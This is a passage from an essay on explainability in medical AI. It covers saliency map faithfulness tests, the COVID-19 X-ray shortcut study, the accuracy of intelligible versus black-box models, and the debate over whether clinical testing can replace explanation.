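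The other main kind of test compares saliency maps with the areas experts mark on the same images. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the best-known example, a 2022 study by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree. The researchers measured how much the maps and the second group's outlines overlapped with the reference, and whether the most important point in each fell inside it.

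Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 24.0% worse than the radiologists' and it placed the most important point correctly 29.4% less often. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% worse. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. It beat the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

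The model detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the most important point on the map fell inside the device only 35.5% of the time. The model may have recognised these patients by something other than the device, in which case a faithful map should miss the device, or it may have used the device and the map was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that either the model or the method could cause poor agreement.

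Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly follow the same two designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes a more readable type of image model, repeats the scrambling test and finds little similarity between the maps before and after, which is the desired result. The maps in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* agreed with radiologists far better than the earlier chest X-ray maps did. Across 912 CT images, the average overlap was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match, and the map's most important point fell within the tumour 91% of the time. This shows that a map can be good at finding tumours, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model can respond to the right region for a reason that no radiologist would accept.

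Clinicians' ratings are even weaker evidence. Clinicians rated 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, at an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. All 100 maps came from correct classifications, so the review did not test whether the maps look equally convincing when the model is wrong. Even so, 9 of them appeared to highlight an artefact in the image.

Explanations can also be unstable. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites a finding that the stability of explanations in medical imaging fell by as much as 53% after researchers added 10% noise to the input. According to the review, explanations can change substantially while the prediction stays the same. If a barely visible change to a scan moves the highlighted region without changing the diagnosis, at least one of the two explanations is probably a poor account of what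 the model did.

### The COVID-19 models that read the labels

Explanations have nevertheless helped researchers find serious faults. Early in the pandemic, many papers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built models in the same way and investigated what the models had learned.

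The weakness was in the data, because the 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of images from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. A model that relies on such a difference has learned a shortcut, meaning a pattern that works on the training data but has little to do with the disease.

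Models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays did well on new images from the same sources as their training data, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the original collection, although the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays, and tried to identify the shortcuts only after seeing performance fall.

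Saliency maps suggested which parts of the image the model might have relied on. Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Many also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm.

The researchers then trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. This works like a counterfactual explanation, since the alterations show what separates the two groups. The network changed the appearance of the lungs, but it also added and removed side markers and changed the image borders.

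DeGrave and colleagues tested the suspected shortcuts directly. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost always had a smaller effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

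These experiments are much stronger evidence than the maps. If the score changes when the marker is changed, that shows the model used the marker, whereas highlighting on a map only suggests it. The maps were still valuable because an X-ray contains thousands of things one could alter, and the researchers could use the maps to choose where to start.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, partly because testing at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. Their models could predict a patient's sex from an X-ray at both sets of hospitals, so if men were more likely to have COVID-19 everywhere, a model could score well in both places without detecting the disease. *To explain or not to explain?* records the opposing view that accuracy and validation matter more than explanations.

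### One X-ray at a time

A clinician at the bedside could not have done what these researchers did. She has one X-ray and one map. If the map highlights the lungs, as some of the maps in the study did, she sees nothing wrong. She has no images from a second hospital to compare, doesn't know that the positive and negative training images used different lettering, and can't swap the markers and run the model again.

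A radiologist might happen to see a map that highlights only the letter "R". That should make her suspicious, and she would be right to set the result aside. But the chance of seeing such a map in a few cases may be small. If 9% of maps reveal a fault, which is the share of PulmoX-Net maps with visible artefacts, a doctor who looks at five maps has a 62% chance of seeing none that do. An auditor who looks at 1,000 would expect to see about 90.

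Janizek made the same point to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where he and his colleagues worked. He said that the system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many images. This suggests that such explanations are more useful to the people who develop, buy and monitor a tool than to the doctor using it. The doctor could still help by reporting odd maps, provided that someone collects and investigates the reports.

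### When explanations disagree

Explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Sometimes the differences are small. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, which describes a tool for screening US-bound immigrants and refugees for tuberculosis, compares Grad-CAM with another method, XRAI. The two mostly highlighted similar regions but occasionally differed in how large and severe the abnormality appeared.

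In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps of correct predictions consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, mostly in the lower lungs. Finer maps from plain gradients highlighted similar regions, but also heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might never suspect that the model could be relying on these features instead of signs of disease.

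Rahman and colleagues showed this kind of conflict to clinicians. Between February and July 2024, they interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, using a prototype that predicts whether a patient will trigger an early warning alarm within the next eight hours. The interviews covered correct alerts for two real patients, and for each alert the prototype listed the three main reasons according to each of two explanation methods.

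For one patient, the first method's top reason was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much. Six of the 14 said accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations, and 12 said they would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient alongside everything else they knew. One nurse would take a correct warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because the staff would have to work out what was wrong anyway. However, one senior doctor said information out of context could be enough to make them less certain.

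This attitude is sensible for an alarm whose only purpose is to bring someone to the bedside, but less so for a treatment recommendation, where the reason might determine whether to accept it. The study also can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a wrong alert, when the conflict might be a useful warning. Rahman and colleagues recommend testing cases where the tool's prediction is plausible but conflicts with what the clinician expects.

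The clinicians had no good way to decide which list was right. A neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth", so the doctor was judging plausibility. The researchers checked whether a list included the vital sign that set off the alarm, but this test has a similar limit. A model that predicts an alarm hours in advance may have relied on a different reading, which a faithful explanation would list instead.

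Both lists could be faithful. In the two-input example, the main reason for the same model's output was blood pressure when the method treated the inputs as unrelated, and lactate when it did not. A tool could reduce the confusion by showing what it compares the patient with and how it handles related readings. But a doctor usually sees only one list, with no indication that another method would have put a different reason at the top.

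## Whether explainability costs accuracy

A doctor who can't tell which of two post-hoc explanations is right wouldn't have this problem with a model she could read directly. The usual objection is that such a model would be less accurate.

The trade-off claim is that the best intelligible model for a task performs worse than the best black box. The earlier comparison of ward scores doesn't test this because, although eCARTv5 clearly beat NEWS, an intelligible model with the same inputs as eCARTv5 might have closed much of the gap.

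Adding a post-hoc explanation to a black-box model does not reduce its accuracy, because the predictions stay the same, but the explanation may not reflect how the model produced them. The claimed trade-off is about how much accuracy a doctor would have to give up for an explanation that is certain to do so.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of their methods learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

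The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their risk.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, versus 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. On another dataset they led by about 0.02. The researchers assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They were more worried about patterns they hadn't found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned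 that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but with a weight they could see and change.

### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a generalised additive model with pairwise terms. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. β₀ is a baseline, the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one input, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, and people can read it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which there are no pair terms and every curve is a straight line.

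The software first fits a curve for each input, then uses the remaining errors to rank the possible pairs of inputs. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs and therefore 1,035 possible pairs, and the model kept ten.

The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70, then climbs to +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, which is −2.2 in log odds, and a patient's other inputs add nothing. A 45-year-old then has log odds of −2.47, or a risk of 7.8%, while an 86-year-old has log odds of −1.85, or a risk of 13.6%. For the 71-year-old woman in the earlier examples, age would make almost no difference.

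The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may occur because retirement changed people's insurance and their willingness to seek care early, and the second because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump could also be an artefact. They assume that black boxes such as boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, contain similar jumps that nobody notices.

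### Finding and editing the asthma term

The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 11% died. In the new model, as in the old ones, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues write that an expert can repair this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one barely changes the average prediction.

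The other curves showed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had coded every rate in that range as zero, meaning normal.

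Editing the model takes medical judgment, since the data cannot show how dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients who don't get intensive care. An edit may also correct only part of an error. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations and change when developers add or remove inputs. If many asthma patients also have a record of chronic lung disease, deleting only the asthma term would leave some of the error in place.

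The researchers compared the AUCs of five kinds of model on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
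| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The table leaves out neural networks, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, describes the additive model as equal to the best networks from the 1990s. Logistic regression did worse on the pneumonia data partly because it used age and other measurements grouped into ranges that experts had chosen. When the additive model used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over logistic regression.

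These figures don't measure the benefit of correcting the asthma term. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model that predicted a low risk for them was right. Editing the term would probably lower the measured AUC while making the model safer to use.

The readmission model is harder to call intelligible because it had nearly 4,000 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could look at the six terms that contributed most to one patient's risk, but nobody is likely to check every term. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even a single curve or heat map from such models is often too irregular to compare with medical knowledge. His alternative restricts the effect of each pair of inputs to one smooth bump. On six benchmark datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs. Stricter standards of readability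 may therefore reduce accuracy a little, even among intelligible models.

### Rudin's argument against black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a strong advocate of intelligible models, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018). She argues that when the inputs are structured and meaningful, as in most patient records, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

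She also thinks post-hoc explanations are a poor substitute. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. A user who can't see which factors a model used will also struggle to combine its output with other information, as with the frail patient discussed earlier.

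She argues that comparing models on a fixed dataset understates the value of intelligible ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Larger improvements came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. The heart rate curve is a medical example of the kind of mistake a readable model exposes.

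Rudin uses the idea of a Rashomon set, all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best, to explain why accurate, intelligible models should exist in so many fields. Data from a limited number of patients can rarely settle which of many models is right. Random forests and neural networks, for instance, often perform alike on the same data although they work very differently. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read.

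The argument gives developers a reason to look for an intelligible model, but it can't guarantee that they will find one for a particular task. It also seems weaker for very large datasets, because a million records can reveal differences between models that look equally accurate on a few thousand.

One of Rudin's main examples is also limited as evidence. A model with three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, predicted re-arrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 factors. But Rudin notes that COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, so the comparison shows that a simple model can match an expensive one, not that it can match the best black box.

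Rudin considers two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger rule would ban deploying a black box when an intelligible model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of the intelligible alternatives. She concedes that intelligible models take more expertise and computing time to build, that companies can't easily profit from a formula anyone can copy, and that too broad a rule could drive companies away from useful work.

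The stronger rule would also need a definition of "equally well". A hospital and a supplier could easily disagree about whether a gap of 0.01 in AUC matters, or whether a tie at one hospital would hold at another. The weaker rule avoids most of these disputes, and it would give buyers a comparison they can't easily make themselves.

A different objection is that an intelligible model may not help the people who use it, since a formula that a statistician can read may mean little to a nurse. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that intelligible models were not inherently more explainable.

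### Patient records

For tables of patient data, the gap in accuracy between explainable and opaque models is often small. In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for clinical prediction. In the comparisons at low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage on average.

Since then, the main new methods have been tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained on millions of artificial tables. A hospital gives it the records of past patients and the record of a new patient, and it predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) suggests that such models could help most where labelled cases are scarce, as is common in medicine.

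*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight datasets from a hospital in Jining, China. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN* compared three models on a small group of patients, and *RAD-TFM* (2026) included healthcare data in a broader comparison. The table shows AUCs from all three papers.

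| Dataset | Logistic regression | Best black box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jining, dataset 1 | 0.831 | 0.887 | 0.056 |
| Jining, dataset 2 | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.001 |
| Jining, dataset 5 | 0.887 | 0.901 | 0.014 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.728 | 0.822 | 0.094 |
| *RAD-TFM*, SPECTF_1600 | 0.780 | 0.852 | 0.072 |
| *RAD-TFM*, SPECTF_337 | 0.928 | 0.951 | 0.023 |

The black-box model performed better in every comparison, sometimes by a lot. The Parkinson's result is the least certain because each model's AUC varied widely between subsets of the patients.

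More importantly, logistic regression is rarely the best intelligible model, so these differences probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an intelligible model. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that on one of seven general datasets, logistic regression scored 0.358 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, while boosted trees scored 0.974. But a decision tree scored 0.932, and the paper's own intelligible neural network scored 0.955. That network came within 0.02 of the best black box, or beat it, on six of the seven datasets, although its developers ran the comparison themselves.

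Finding the best intelligible model can require trying several methods. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 intelligible methods on 216 datasets. For tasks with two possible outcomes, such as predicting whether a patient will die, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't predict which would be. A developer who gives up after trying one intelligible method may therefore wrongly conclude that intelligible models are less accurate. Billa and colleagues didn't test black boxes, but they cite an earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between intelligibility and accuracy.

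Newer black boxes don't always widen the accuracy gap either. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with twelve older methods on twelve clinical tasks. TabPFN beat the best older method on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02, and its median running time was more than five times as long. The best older method was always a combination of many decision trees, never logistic regression, so these results compare one black box with another. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that a later version, TabPFN-3, did worse than boosted trees on two large intensive care databases.

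Some researchers are trying to combine foundation models with readable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that outputs the curves of an additive model. If such methods work well on clinical data, hospitals may not need to choose between the two.

### Images, signals and text

Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself. An additive model with a curve for every pixel of a chest X-ray would be inaccurate, and no radiologist could read it. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains in this area. More generally, the survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) argues that complex models can be more accurate than simple ones when the relationship they have to learn is complicated and there are enough varied data to learn it from. Both conditions often hold for images.

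Researchers have tried to build readable steps into neural networks. One example is the prototype model, which learns typical patches for each category from its training images, such as the head or throat of a particular species of bird. It measures how closely each region of a new image resembles these patches, then adds up the similarities for each category, giving some more weight than others. It chooses the category with the highest total. Because the network uses the matched patches to calculate its answer, they are not a post-hoc explanation.

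According to Rudin, the prototype networks built so far were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train. Her example is bird identification, which doesn't settle the question for X-rays. A radiologist using such a network can see that it matched a spot on her patient's scan to a spot on an earlier cancer patient's scan, but not why, because the network learned its own measure of similarity. The match could rest on the spot's ragged edge or on the brightness of the image.

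A concept-based model bases its prediction on named findings. For a spot on a scan, it might first estimate whether the edge is ragged and whether the spot has grown since the last scan. A simple formula then turns those estimates into a probability of cancer. The radiologist can see how much the ragged edge contributed to that probability. If the model has wrongly reported a ragged edge, she can correct the finding and see how the probability changes.

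This design can lose accuracy because anything in the image that isn't on the list of findings can't affect the result, even if it would have helped. A longer list reduces the loss, but experts have to annotate more findings on the training images. The step from pixels to findings also remains a black box, so the model could still be using a label on the X-ray to decide that the lung looks abnormal.

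Signals and text raise the same difficulty. A developer could reduce a heart tracing to a few standard measurements and put them into an additive model, but the model would miss anything those measurements don't capture. Caruana and colleagues included summaries of doctors' notes in their readmission model, but as separate inputs rather than prose. A system that must read a whole consultation and answer in sentences has no obvious intelligible equivalent.

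### What a small loss means for patients

A loss of only 0.02 in AUC can mean five more missed deaths per 1,000 patients. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with pneumonia, of whom 100 will die. It can use a black box with an AUC of 0.86 or an intelligible model with an AUC of 0.84, which is close to the choice that the researchers faced in the 1990s. The number of deaths each model misses also depends on how its scores are distributed and where the hospital sets the threshold. If the scores of patients who die and of patients who survive follow bell curves of equal width, and the hospital sets both models to flag 90 of the 900 survivors, the black box flags about 60 of the 100 patients who die and the intelligible model flags about 55.

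Real differences in accuracy between models vary by dataset and can vanish. On the first Jining dataset, logistic regression identified 84% of the patients who had the outcome and TabPFN identified 88%, with nearly the same specificity. Logistic regression therefore missed 44 more cases for every 1,000 patients with the outcome. On the second dataset, it identified slightly more cases than TabPFN.

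The five deaths must be weighed against errors that only an intelligible model would reveal. Suppose another 15 of the 1,000 patients have asthma and will survive only if they go to intensive care. Similar past patients are recorded as survivors, so both models initially give these 15 low scores. If an expert corrects the asthma term in the intelligible model, it might flag nine of them. The black box might flag three, because nobody has noticed its asthma pattern. It would miss six more of these patients than the intelligible model, which outweighs its advantage of five. With ten such patients and the same proportions, the black box would still be ahead by one.

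The result depends on invented numbers. A hospital would not know the real ones, because it can't count errors it hasn't found. The comparison also assumes that someone reads the curves and knows what to correct. An additive model that nobody checks makes the same mistake about asthma as the black box and also misses the five other deaths.

### What members of the public chose

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England. They spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the evidence, then voted on which of three automated systems to use in four situations. The first system was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions. The second was as accurate as the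 experts and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation.

| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with suspected offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

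Jurors who chose accuracy in the medical cases said it would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One compared a transplant match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In the other two cases, more jurors wanted explanations that would help people improve their prospects or expose bias. Even in the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it was at least fairly important for the patient to receive an explanation.

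The medical and non-medical votes are not perfectly comparable, because the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the jurors were more ambivalent than the official report suggests, and that considering other forms of explanation might have led to different findings.

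The juries were also judging explanations for patients, and doctors may want more explanation because they are responsible for the decision. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the survey did not ask whether they would give up accuracy for it.

The jurors could not choose a system that was both highly accurate and fully explained. The organisers had set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, rather than to match real systems. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that for some medical decisions a simple model does as well as a complex one, so there is no trade-off. They suggest that developers could run a simple model alongside a complex one and show users both results.

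## Whether thorough testing can replace explanation

Most of the jurors would accept a medical system that gave no explanation if it was accurate enough. The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar view in a 2019 essay, and much of the later debate responds to it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

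### London's argument

London's first premise is that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and the reason it works is still uncertain. The benefit to patients was enough to justify using both drugs.

The second premise is that medical theories about mechanisms are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because this group had more cancer and more deaths than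 the control group.

London concludes that evidence a tool works should take priority over an explanation of how it works. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", since a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it will miss more disease.

London still calls for rigorous testing, and wants regulators to restrict each tool to the tasks it has been shown to perform reliably, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test each tool on several datasets and in trials against standard care, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

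London applies this to the asthma pattern in the earlier pneumonia example. In his view, a model with that pattern was right about patients who receive the usual care, so the mistake would have been using it to decide who could go home. This is true, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have noticed the problem, since the model would have passed a test on past patients. A trial in which the model decided admissions could have exposed it, but only by sending home people who needed intensive care, which the researchers avoided by reading the rule.

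### Why lithium, and why this patient

*Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes most uses of black-box AI, calls the point about aspirin and lithium the best objection to its argument. It replies, in a passage Blackman and Veerapen quote, that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows what she considered in choosing it. She might decide against it, for example, if the trials included very few people of her patient's age or ethnicity. When a black box recommends lithium, she knows neither how the drug works nor why the model recommended it.

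Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the people in the model's training data. She could then check for differences in age and ethnicity, but not for problems she wouldn't think to look for. Suppose doctors in the training data rarely ordered kidney tests for healthy people, and the model therefore favours lithium partly because the patient has no recent test. That is a bad reason, since lithium can damage the kidneys, and only a faithful explanation of the individual recommendation would reveal it.

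Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also reject the comparison with drugs. Different medical tools require different levels of understanding, and only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that someone needs to control. They add that not knowing how a treatment works is arguably a problem to solve rather than a reason to accept unexplained AI.

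London's second premise is harder to dispute, but it concerns theories of disease. An explanation of a model's output is a claim about the model, and developers can test that claim by changing the inputs. The mastectomy example is still a useful warning, because a tidy list of reasons could persuade a doctor the way a tidy theory persuaded surgeons.

### Reliability can change

Unlike lithium tablets, the data that a model receives vary between hospitals. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model that, during development, outperformed specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model couldn't grade.

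Reliability can also change after a successful test. If a hospital buys a new analyser whose lactate readings run slightly high, the ward tool will start to overestimate risk, even though the model itself has not changed. A new treatment protocol could have a similar effect by changing which patients deteriorate.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, that transparent development can reveal them, and that explainable models can fail in new places too. The COVID-19 X-ray study partly supports them. Testing at other hospitals showed that the models failed, and explanations then helped the researchers find out why. A hospital deciding only whether to switch a tool off may need just the test results, but a developer who has to repair it also needs the explanations.

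### Few trials and small groups

London's comparison with drugs also assumes that someone runs the trials. Babic, Gerke and colleagues share much of London's view, but they wrote in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that most AI devices on the US market had got there by being substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. Cinà and colleagues add that trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients, and go out of date. They suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial.

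Even a good trial gives little information about small groups of patients. Suppose a tool is right about all 20 kidney transplant patients in a trial. If its true error rate for such patients were 14%, it would still get a perfect record about one time in 20, so their doctors can't rule out an error rate that high. An explanation wouldn't give them the rate either, but it might show that the model treats a transplant patient's usual blood results as signs of a new illness.

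Another objection in the review is that accurate predictions don't necessarily improve patients' health, partly because people respond differently to an algorithm than to a colleague. This is a good reason to test what happens when clinicians use the tool, which London already calls for.

### When the doctor and the model disagree

Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, their errors are independent, and each case has only two possible answers. In 100 cases, they will disagree 26 times. The tool will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8. If the doctor knows nothing else about the tool, her best policy is to follow it every time.

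The calculation shows that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with a black box has a rational way to resolve the disagreement, though some critics say she has none. However, this method means that her own judgment never affects the decision. She can improve on it only if she can recognise some of the eight cases in which she is right.

A list of the tool's inputs would help a clinician if her reason for disagreeing, such as the frailty in the earlier example, isn't on it. If frailty is on the list, she needs to know how much it counted for this patient, and she can't learn that from the list or a trial.

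### Reliability as a reason for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop a philosophical version of the case for testing, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor has good reason to believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

- checks of the program against known solutions and of its results against experimental data
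- tests of whether its results reflect the core features of the model or are artefacts
- its record of successes and failures in use
- the judgment of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem. If a second algorithm explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations alone, but it hardly applies to a model whose formula the doctor can read. They are also inconsistent about transparency. They say their theory doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

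It is also hard to decide which cases show whether a system is reliable for a particular patient. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was reportedly not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital, so a doctor in Copenhagen shouldn't rely on the New York record. By the same reasoning, she shouldn't rely on the Copenhagen hospital's overall record for a patient over 80, or on its record for patients over 80 if hers also has kidney disease. Each narrower group resembles her patient more closely but provides less evidence.

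Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe, and the prediction alone doesn't determine which choice is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons to fear these algorithms.

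### The case against requiring post-hoc explanations

Others reach a position close to London's by criticising the explanations available. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to give clinicians what they want in decisions about individual patients. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, users often can't tell whether an explanation of one result makes sense, so they rely on intuition. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks, Ghassemi would instead use explanations to audit and monitor systems.

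Babic and colleagues call what users gain from post-hoc explanations "ersatz understanding", because users feel they understand the model better when they may not. They also object that legally requiring explanations would push developers towards models that are easy to approximate, which could be less accurate on images and genetic data.

In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Ghassemi, add that explanations tend to be less accurate for borderline cases, where a doctor is most likely to want help. They propose that expert communities verify and certify systems while researchers continue to study how the models work. Their medical example is acetaminophen (paracetamol), a painkiller whose mechanism is still not completely understood. This is much the same argument London made seven years earlier.

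Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's calculation. Scientists learn from simplified models that are strictly false. If an explanation helps a doctor predict how the output would change with a different input, she understands something about the system. That is a reasonable test of an explanation, but popular methods can fail it, as SHAP did in the earlier blood pressure example.

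Cinà and colleagues think Ghassemi's objection applies mainly to images. A doctor looking at a highlighted patch of a scan may see something different in it from what the model used, whereas a glucose reading has a clear meaning. But a doctor who knows that the model used glucose still doesn't know whether the model used it sensibly.

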